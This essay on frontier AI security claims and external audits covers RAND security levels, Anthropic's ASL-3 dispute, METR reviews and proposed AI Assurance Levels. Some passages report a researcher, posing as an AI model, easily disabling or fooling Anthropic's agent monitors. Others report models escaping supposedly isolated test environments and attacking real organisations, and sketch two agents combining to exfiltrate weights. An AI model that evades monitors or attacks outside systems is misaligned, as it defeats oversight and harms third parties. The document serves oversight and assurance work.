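RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at frontier AI companies, to decide which defences belong at each level. It also asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of its 38 attack methods was for each category of attacker. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it stops. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for the attackers at SL4 and SL5.

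The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the list of defences for SL3 is probably better supported than the one for SL5. But both lists come from expert judgement, not from attempts to break into companies that had all the listed defences.

RAND's security levels are defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to withstand, with no standard for the evidence needed to show that it can. A developer could claim SL3 because its own staff had compared its controls with RAND's list, or because an outside team had attacked its systems for six months and failed to reach the model weights.

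Researchers have since extended the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal research know-how. They describe the protection an insight would probably need against a given attacker, but don't tell developers which insights to protect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers, who are drawing up a roadmap and a standard for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Some of the work has to start years ahead because a developer can't build secure facilities or replace its hardware at short notice.

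### Different developers, different yardsticks

In 2025 several developers published frameworks that covered the theft of weights, but they promised different things:

- Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research.
- xAI stated in its risk management framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information.
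- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed independent security audits among the safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities.
- Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Of these, only xAI's statement was a claim about security already in place. Google DeepMind's was a recommendation, OpenAI's concerned how to check controls, and Meta's depended on what Meta considered practicable. Meta had also publicly released the weights of many earlier models, and RAND points out that guarding copies of a model anyone can download has no value.

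Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about one claim for outsiders to dispute it in detail.

### Anthropic's claim of May 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under precautions called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the precautions because it could not rule this out.

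The security half of the AI Safety Level 3 standard, set out in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. States that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope, as are about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

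This claim is much better than the invented one because it names the attackers and the asset. But "highly protected" and "most" don't set a clear threshold for passing. If ten gangs tried to steal the weights and one succeeded, Anthropic would have stopped most of the attempts, but the weights would still have been stolen.

Anthropic also published some evidence for its claim:

| Evidence Anthropic gave | What it supports | What the 2025 report leaves out |
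|---|---|---|
| More than 100 new controls, some of them described | The design covers many routes | Most of the controls, and the settings of those it describes |
| A second person must approve access to weights, for a limited time | One hijacked account is less likely to be enough | Records of requests and approvals |
| Preliminary limits on how fast data can leave | Theft should take longer and be easier to notice | The limits |
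| SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2, a cloud security scheme | Outside firms checked controls and management systems | Whether the checks covered the systems that hold the weights |
| Outside audits of the first ASL-3 design | Outsiders reviewed the plans and suggested important improvements | The auditors' names and their findings |
| Penetration tests and rewards for reporting flaws | Skilled outsiders attacked the company's systems and products | What they could attack and how far they got |
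| 5.2% of employees work on security or related tasks | Anthropic met its own staffing target of 5–10% | Whether their work is effective |

The limit on outgoing data shows why such omissions matter. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 44 hours under a limit of 100 megabits per second, or about 185 days under a limit of 1 megabit per second. Readers of Anthropic's description can't tell which limit is closer to the real one, or how soon anyone would investigate an alarm. Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough "over time", which suggests that they weren't yet low enough in May 2025.

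Anthropic was fairly open about unfinished work. It planned to resolve "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some systems or people were exempt from some rules at launch. An assessor would want the list of exceptions early, since one exempt server with a copy of the weights could matter more than 100 controls on other servers. Anthropic also said it was not claiming total assurance.

### Eight days before the launch

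On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic now called these employees "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access.

The change makes the claim about criminals harder to interpret. Organised cybercrime groups are still in scope, but the engineers they would have most reason to bribe are not. If a gang pays one of these engineers to copy the weights, a reader could attribute the theft to the gang, which is in scope, or to the engineer, who is not. RAND put insiders in the same category as cybercrime syndicates, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3 in this respect.

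Critics quickly objected that criminals often hijack an employee's account instead of attacking a company's servers directly. They argued that a company that doesn't try to defend against its own engineers may also struggle to stop a gang that has taken over an engineer's laptop. They didn't know whether the exclusion covered a handful of administrators or a large share of the technical staff.

Anthropic considered the change minor, arguing that stolen weights were only a small part of the risk that amateurs would use its models to build weapons. That is a reason to accept weaker security, but it doesn't show how strong the security was.

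The critics also suspected that Anthropic had weakened its security standard because it could not meet the old one. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic might also have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 required ASL-3 and which controls were working that day. The published documents don't settle the question.

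### The people who run the data centres

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this made the ASL-3 claim doubtful. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard.) His argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and its policy made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
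2. Copies of the weights sit in many of those companies' ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at a host ordered a theft, the host's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. It is extremely difficult to protect a machine from a competent attacker who has unlimited physical access to it.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it probably couldn't deliver, but he didn't call its choice reckless. It is fair to separate the accuracy of the promise from the likelihood of theft, since a security claim can be false even if nobody ever exploits the weakness.

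Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where Anthropic deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He added that he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that a host couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that the 14 May change addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

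Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point in public. He read "insiders" to include people at the hosting companies who have access to the relevant systems, which put a theft arranged by a host's executives out of scope. He supported this reading with the US government's definition of an insider threat. He also doubted that the companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

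Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that Anthropic's definition depends on access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data centre employee may have without permission to access the weights themselves.

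An outsider could not settle this dispute from the public documents alone. The policy didn't state whether a host's employees were insiders, so readers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether Anthropic kept its promise. Only Anthropic and its partners knew how many people had access. The hosts' actual protections were also private. According to the 2025 report, partners had to have controls equivalent to Anthropic's, including protection against insiders, access approval and penetration tests, but Anthropic published no evidence that anyone had checked these controls.

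Anthropic could have fixed the first problem with one sentence. A Common Criteria security target would require the vendor to list either the host's trustworthiness as an assumption or the host's staff as a threat, so a buyer could see which applied. Resolving the other two problems requires access to contracts, staff lists and machines, and neither Anthropic nor its hosts could safely publish all of that. An independent assessor could examine this material in confidence, but would need permission from both Anthropic and its hosts.

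### The policy and Risk Report of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and published the first of a new series of reports on the risks from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's earlier lists of required controls as "overly rigid". Anthropic kept the goal of being highly protected against most attackers, but it is no longer bound by the detailed list of requirements for meeting that goal.

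The report lists ten notable controls, some of them specific enough to test. For example, staff with privileged access to cloud systems must log in again every hour, and only devices approved by Anthropic can connect to systems that contain weights. An assessor could check the first by trying to stay logged in for more than an hour. Anthropic withheld part of its description of the two-person approval rule and one entire appendix, citing public safety.

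The policy still covers corporate espionage and excludes sophisticated insiders. Its definition of a sophisticated insider hasn't changed, so it still doesn't settle whether a host's employees count. Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision of the next policy.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends industry-wide security roughly at SL4. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development. It states that it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own. The SL4 recommendation is therefore not a claim that Anthropic has reached that level or a promise that it will.

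Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That doesn't refute the ASL-3 claim, because using a model without permission is different from copying its weights. But even a true claim about weights leaves out much of what people mean by "secure".

### What METR found by reading documents

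METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews show what experts can find out when a developer gives them private documents and answers their questions, but none was a security audit.

The reviews began with a pilot, for which Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR again saw an unredacted version and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

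METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. Anthropic argued that the model could not yet replace the company's junior researchers, and that AI research would probably be among the first fields a model could automate. Opus 4.6 had become too good for most tests of this ability to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

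METR read the survey questions and summaries of what happened afterwards. It found several problems:

- The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
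- The questionnaire's title and opening told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. One table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but not the employees whose answers were reassuring.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.

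METR also questioned the reasoning. AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, so showing that a model can't do everything doesn't show that the risk is low.

In the version of its review that covers Anthropic's report as published, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if the report had been its only evidence. It nevertheless agreed because it had tested the model itself, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a whole field of research.

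The missing answer shows what access to private material adds. Anthropic had mentioned the five employees in other public documents, but only someone who corresponded with the company could learn that one of them never answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so the review probably also improved the public record.

But reading could not establish what Opus 4.6 was able to do, so METR relied on tests and experience for that. A reviewer with similar access to Anthropic's security documents might well find a control with 40 exceptions or a summary that omits a failed penetration test, but would not learn from them whether a gang would break in.

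Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing the review. It made no redactions and let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice. In future, METR wants developers to be able to redact reviews but not block them. As long as developers can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than reviews overall.

### What METR found by testing

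METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The concern was that an agent might start operating without its developer's control. This overlaps with security, but METR did not assess whether criminals could steal the weights.

One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the role of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR (2026). But METR said the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and therefore concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

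Anthropic's February report is more reassuring about one such monitor, a language model that reviews the agents' actions. The monitor caught 91% of the 187 prepared examples of misbehaviour in one set, 100% of 37 in another and 98% of 46 in a third. These figures and METR's result can both be right, because prepared examples don't adapt to the monitor, while the researcher could look for its weak points, much as Nasr and colleagues did with defences against jailbreaks. METR may also have tested a different set of monitors.

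Even a careful reader of the February report would probably not have predicted METR's result from those percentages. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outsider try, since it could have published only the percentages.

By late summer, external review had become less certain. Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review, but had not done so when the blogger thezvi (2026) published a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

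### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026 several developers learned that AI models had reached real systems from test environments the developers believed were isolated. The tests measured hacking skills, so the developers had run the models without some of the safeguards that protect the public.

Anthropic disclosed four such cases. The Next Web reports that in each one, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model was connected to the internet by mistake. The models then attacked or gained access to other organisations' systems. The same outside company had built all four tests.

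Anthropic found the cases in its own records. It searched about 481 million transcripts, which are logs of what its models wrote and did, and marked 9.2 million for closer examination. It disclosed three cases on 30 July. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

A small sample would almost certainly have missed them. Suppose ten of the 481 million transcripts showed a model on the open internet. An assessor who read a million at random, far more than a person could read, would have about a 2% chance of finding any of the ten.

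In another case, the victim noticed the attack before the AI developer did. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

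If an assessor had visited one of these developers in the spring to check whether its test environments were isolated, the test plan would have described them as isolated, and the engineers would honestly have told her the same. The documents and interviews would have agreed because both came from the same mistaken belief, and she would probably have repeated it in her report.

She needed evidence that didn't depend on what the staff believed, such as network records from outside the test environment or an attempt to open a harmless website from inside it. The developer would also have needed to repeat these checks whenever it or its supplier changed something.

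## How much would the proposed AI Assurance Levels establish?

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers. AAL-1 gives "limited" assurance, AAL-2 "moderate", AAL-3 "high" and AAL-4 "very high". At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own account. An audit can cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, social harms such as emotional dependence, and information security, including protection against the theft of model weights.

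### The four levels

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Methods | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; written representations; an organisation chart | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on the model; document review; interviews with key staff | One organisation or a small team |
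| AAL-2 | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; security documents, decision records and past incidents | Repeats of some company tests; extensive attacks on the AI systems; a check that the audited model is the deployed one; interviews across departments | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect |
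| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, weights, training data and buildings | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification system itself | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They also list what an auditor at each level could and couldn't detect, with an example of a conclusion she might reach:

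| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect | Example conclusion, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules this time |
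| AAL-3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampering in the chip supply chain | We can see every major training run, and computing records rule out hidden ones above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Hardware checks and cryptographic records show that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

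None of the example conclusions concerns stolen weights, but the levels can be applied to the claim about the criminal group. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the rule that two engineers must approve every transfer, and the head of security tells her that everyone follows it. At AAL-2, she also sees records of past incidents and talks to engineers in several departments, so she may well learn that one team is exempt. At AAL-3, she can open the settings of any server she chooses, and monitoring software alerts her when they change. At AAL-4, she also considers that the managers may be hiding a server from her.

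Even then, she may not know whether the group could break in. Brundage and colleagues say elsewhere that attacks by testers should be a core part of security audits, but the methods they list for the four levels don't include an attempt to steal the weights. The attacks at AAL-1 and AAL-2 target the AI systems, and those at AAL-4 target the verification system. An auditor could add a simulated theft at any level from AAL-2 up, but a buyer who sees only "AAL-3" can't tell whether the auditor did.

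### AAL-1 and EAL1

AAL-1 includes tests of the model's behaviour. These tests don't show who can copy the model's weights, even if the model refuses 10,000 requests to write malicious code. For claims about the organisation, the auditor relies on representations, documents and interviews, and takes the representations largely at face value.

The Common Criteria has no level like this, since even EAL1 requires the evaluator to test the product's claimed security functions.

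Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits, but the review involved even less testing than the description of AAL-1 suggests. The evidence METR lists includes Anthropic's own test results, observations of deployed models and information about safeguards. METR had tested some Claude models earlier, but not specifically for this review. It also acknowledged that its practices would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

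Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 engagement is too limited to qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. They include it because it is better than self-assessment, which is a reasonable justification. But for a claim about stolen weights, AAL-1's "limited assurance" can mean that nobody outside the company has inspected any of its servers.

### Four abstraction errors

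An auditor can be right about everything she examined but still reach the wrong conclusion about a company by treating one part of it, or a simplified picture of it, as the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

**Portfolio blindness** occurs when the auditor examines the most visible system and overlooks the others. A developer may guard its flagship model closely while a customized version sits in a customer's data centre, protected by whatever security the customer has installed. If the customized version is nearly as capable, a thief has good reason to target it first.

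**Configuration drift** after an audit can make its findings out of date. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that only the gateway can send weights out of the cluster. In April an engineer installs a backup program that copies every disk to another site each night. Someone reading the audit report in May couldn't tell from it that the finding is no longer true.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call **non-compositional security**. For example, a developer might use one AI agent that can read the weights but has no internet connection, and another that can use the internet but has no permission to read the weights. An auditor who tested each agent separately would find it safe. But if both have access to the same shared folder, the first can leave a copy of the weights there for the second to send out.

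**Boundary mismatch** means mistaking the security of a product for the security of the company. Customers' accounts may have strong passwords, rate limits and abuse monitoring even though hundreds of researchers share one password for the storage system behind the product. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

These errors are the main argument for auditing companies as a whole. An auditor who visits more often can catch configuration drift, but she'll still miss the customer's copy if it was never on her list. At AAL-1, she knowingly accepts the risk of most of the four errors. AAL-2 rules out some kinds of drift, because she checks that the deployed model is the one she examined. At AAL-3, all company activities are in scope unless somebody gives a reason to leave one out.

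### How AALs differ from EALs

An AAL applies to conclusions about a company, whereas an EAL applies to one version of one product. From AAL-3 up, a developer can't leave its research cluster out of the audit the way a vendor can leave remote support out of the target of evaluation and still get its EAL certificate. An old EAL certificate remains accurate for the version it covers, but a company keeps changing, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changes.

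The AALs also leave more to the assessor's judgement than the EALs do. A product that misses a single component of EAL4 doesn't get EAL4, whereas the AALs describe "typical" access and methods. If an auditor gets everything on the AAL-2 list except the records of past incidents, she has to decide whether the audit is still AAL-2, and another auditor might decide differently.

The scales also differ in that AVA_VAN numbers concern the attacker, whereas a higher AAL means that the auditor allowed for more deception by the company. At AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her, at AAL-3 she can catch most concealment, and only AAL-4 is designed for a company that will exploit any opportunity to cheat.

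An AAL therefore does not show how capable a thief the company can stop. A useful public statement would also need a security level, for example "SL3 for the weights of all current models, checked at AAL-2".

### Checking without exposing secrets

An auditor who can open any server becomes another person the criminal group might bribe. Developers also fear that she could take trade secrets to a rival. Brundage and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off, a term from arms control, and discuss several ways to ease it.

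The simplest option is for the auditor to work in the developer's offices on the developer's laptops. She can read an unredacted network diagram, but she leaves with only her notes and conclusions. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements, in which a "clean team" studies confidential files and stays out of business decisions that the files could influence.

Secure enclaves can protect both the developer's model and the auditor's tests. The developer loads its model into the enclave, and the auditor loads her tests. The tests run there, and only the agreed results come out, so she can't copy the weights and the developer can't train its next model on her questions. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

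An enclave depends on hardware attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a built-in secret key. If the auditor gets the fingerprint she expected, she knows which program is running without trusting the engineer who started it. She still has to trust the chip, and that trust can be misplaced. TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK both extracted secret keys from certified chips.

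Signed records apply the same idea to past events. During training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. It can't secretly change any of these later, because they would no longer match the fingerprints. The developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about private data without revealing it. For instance, it might prove that each of the 2,000 transfers in its log had two different approvers, without naming them. But the proof covers only the log, so it can't rule out a theft that bypassed the gateway.

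Compute accounting means tracking what all the chips were doing. Suppose a cluster of 50,000 chips runs for 30 days, which makes 36 million chip-hours, and the developer can explain 98% of them. The unexplained 720,000 chip-hours would be enough to run 1,000 chips secretly for the whole month. The auditor can therefore put a limit on the size of any hidden training run. The method hardly helps to detect theft of model weights, because copying a file takes almost no computing power. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone who carries the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

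| Technique | What it can prove | What the auditor still has to trust | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | What the records and systems she opens contain | That nobody has left out a system or record | At Anthropic and OpenAI, from autumn 2026 |
| Secure enclave | The agreed tests ran on one particular model | The chip, and that customers get the same model | Small models only |
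| Signed records | Nobody changed the records afterwards | That the entries were true and complete when made | Research; proofs are still too slow for routine use on large models |
| Compute accounting | An upper limit on undisclosed computing | The list of chips and the meters | Brundage and colleagues still call it technically challenging |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip has loaded | The chip's designer, factory and secret key | As part of enclaves, not across a whole developer |
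| Short-notice inspection | What a site looks like before staff can rearrange it | That the list of sites is complete | Brundage and colleagues report none at an AI developer |

In nearly every row, the auditor has to trust that nobody has left anything out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. One remedy they suggest is to reward employees who report hidden computing or theft, since an engineer can report an unlisted server that cryptography can't reveal.

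### Were the 2026 dates met?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 immediately achievable, which was easy to defend because METR had already done something similar. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, provided companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect intellectual property. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates were uncertain and depended on heavy investment.

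Parts of AAL-2 existed by the middle of the year. In February, METR published its approach to protecting developers' confidential information. By the end of March, it had also read unredacted risk reports and spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitors.

But AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors to work across a company for months, and no audit from that period appears to have claimed the level. The conditions weren't met either. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that there were still no standards for what evaluators working inside a developer should see or how they should report it. Developers and evaluators were still arguing about trade secrets in October. The AAL-2 date therefore seems to have passed before the methods were ready for general use, though they had been tried in places.

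### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public, Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedding evaluators in January as a low-tech way to monitor a company continuously, and noted that US regulators already monitor major banks and nuclear plants this way.

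The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One precaution under discussion was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators. That might prevent leaks, but an engineer is less likely to admit to a shortcut while a colleague from head office is listening. OpenAI told Reuters it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

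#### Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first grant of employee-like access to an outside evaluator, METR. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

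Anthropic employees may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

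METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes its aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

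According to the blogger Zvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Such an estimate is useful for judging how fast the risks are growing, but not whether anyone can steal the weights.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

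- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
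- Goodfire analyses the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They have no access to Slack, where employees message one another. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

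Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms at length. They also restrict Apollo's use of interviews. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that his team switches off a monitor on busy nights. If Apollo can't find logs to prove it, it can publish the claim only if OpenAI attests to it. Such an attestation is a representation, so the public would be relying on the company's word for something an outsider discovered. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

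Zvi welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible, but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree with him. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

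#### Where this falls on the scale

For alignment risk, METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3. METR's team can watch decisions as they happen and talk to staff in many roles. But AAL-3 also calls for several auditors and the authority to examine anything, while METR is a single auditor and some subjects are off limits to it.

OpenAI's pilots are harder to assign to a level. Access to source code and unfinished models goes beyond AAL-1, but the engagements are short and narrow, which makes them closer to AAL-1 than to a months-long assessment of the company. Zvi points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is much of what an audit is for.

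Neither programme has yet reached any level for weight theft, because neither has announced an assessment of it. This may be fairly easy to change at Anthropic. An auditor doesn't need customer data or model architecture to find out whether an engineer can copy a file without approval, so the restrictions on METR would be a minor obstacle, though METR would probably need to bring in penetration testers. The limits on conversation at OpenAI would be a bigger obstacle, because staff tend to mention shortcuts in casual messages and unscheduled conversations.

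### Objections to the levels

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, partly agrees with the complaint that the levels are too vague to use. In *The Launch of AVERI*, about the non-profit he co-founded to promote such audits, he writes that the paper provides "only a vision" and that actual standards need much more detail. A first standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as disclosing the evaluator's identity and the limits they worked under. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" that is specific enough to act on.

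The paper has good reason not to fix every step, since it warns that companies would aim at the measure rather than at safety and that a detailed standard for AI could be out of date within months. These concerns are more convincing for tests of a model's behaviour than for security. Trying to move a dummy file out of a cluster without a second approval will be just as good a test in two years. The paper also notes that penetration testing is better established than AI evaluation. It could therefore have specified a minimum set of security tests for each AAL and left the rest to judgement.

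Staffing is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading that employee-level access brings. He has seen auditors of large organisations find real problems wherever they had time to look and miss the rest. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have asked for. The two don't really disagree, since Krell also prefers six evaluators to none, but he thinks readers should treat the findings as those of a pilot.

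Planned investment in evaluation suggests that thorough audits may cost more than Brundage and colleagues estimated, which was several million dollars for a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Anthropic and Accenture, the consulting firm that will also supply embedded evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. That money would fund a whole new line of work rather than one audit, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, several million dollars looks low for continuous checks of hardware, buildings and staff at a company with many data centres.

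A dishonest company could pass the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. They want AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, the auditor samples systems and assumes that the company isn't deceiving her. A developer that knew of a serious security hole in one of its storage clusters, weeks before an important launch, could steer her towards other clusters. It still seems right not to require a higher level, because AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and requiring either would probably have produced no audits or fake ones. Carelessness is probably also more common than fraud, and an AAL-2 auditor can catch a good deal of it. But the conclusions of an AAL-2 report depend partly on the honesty of the audited company.

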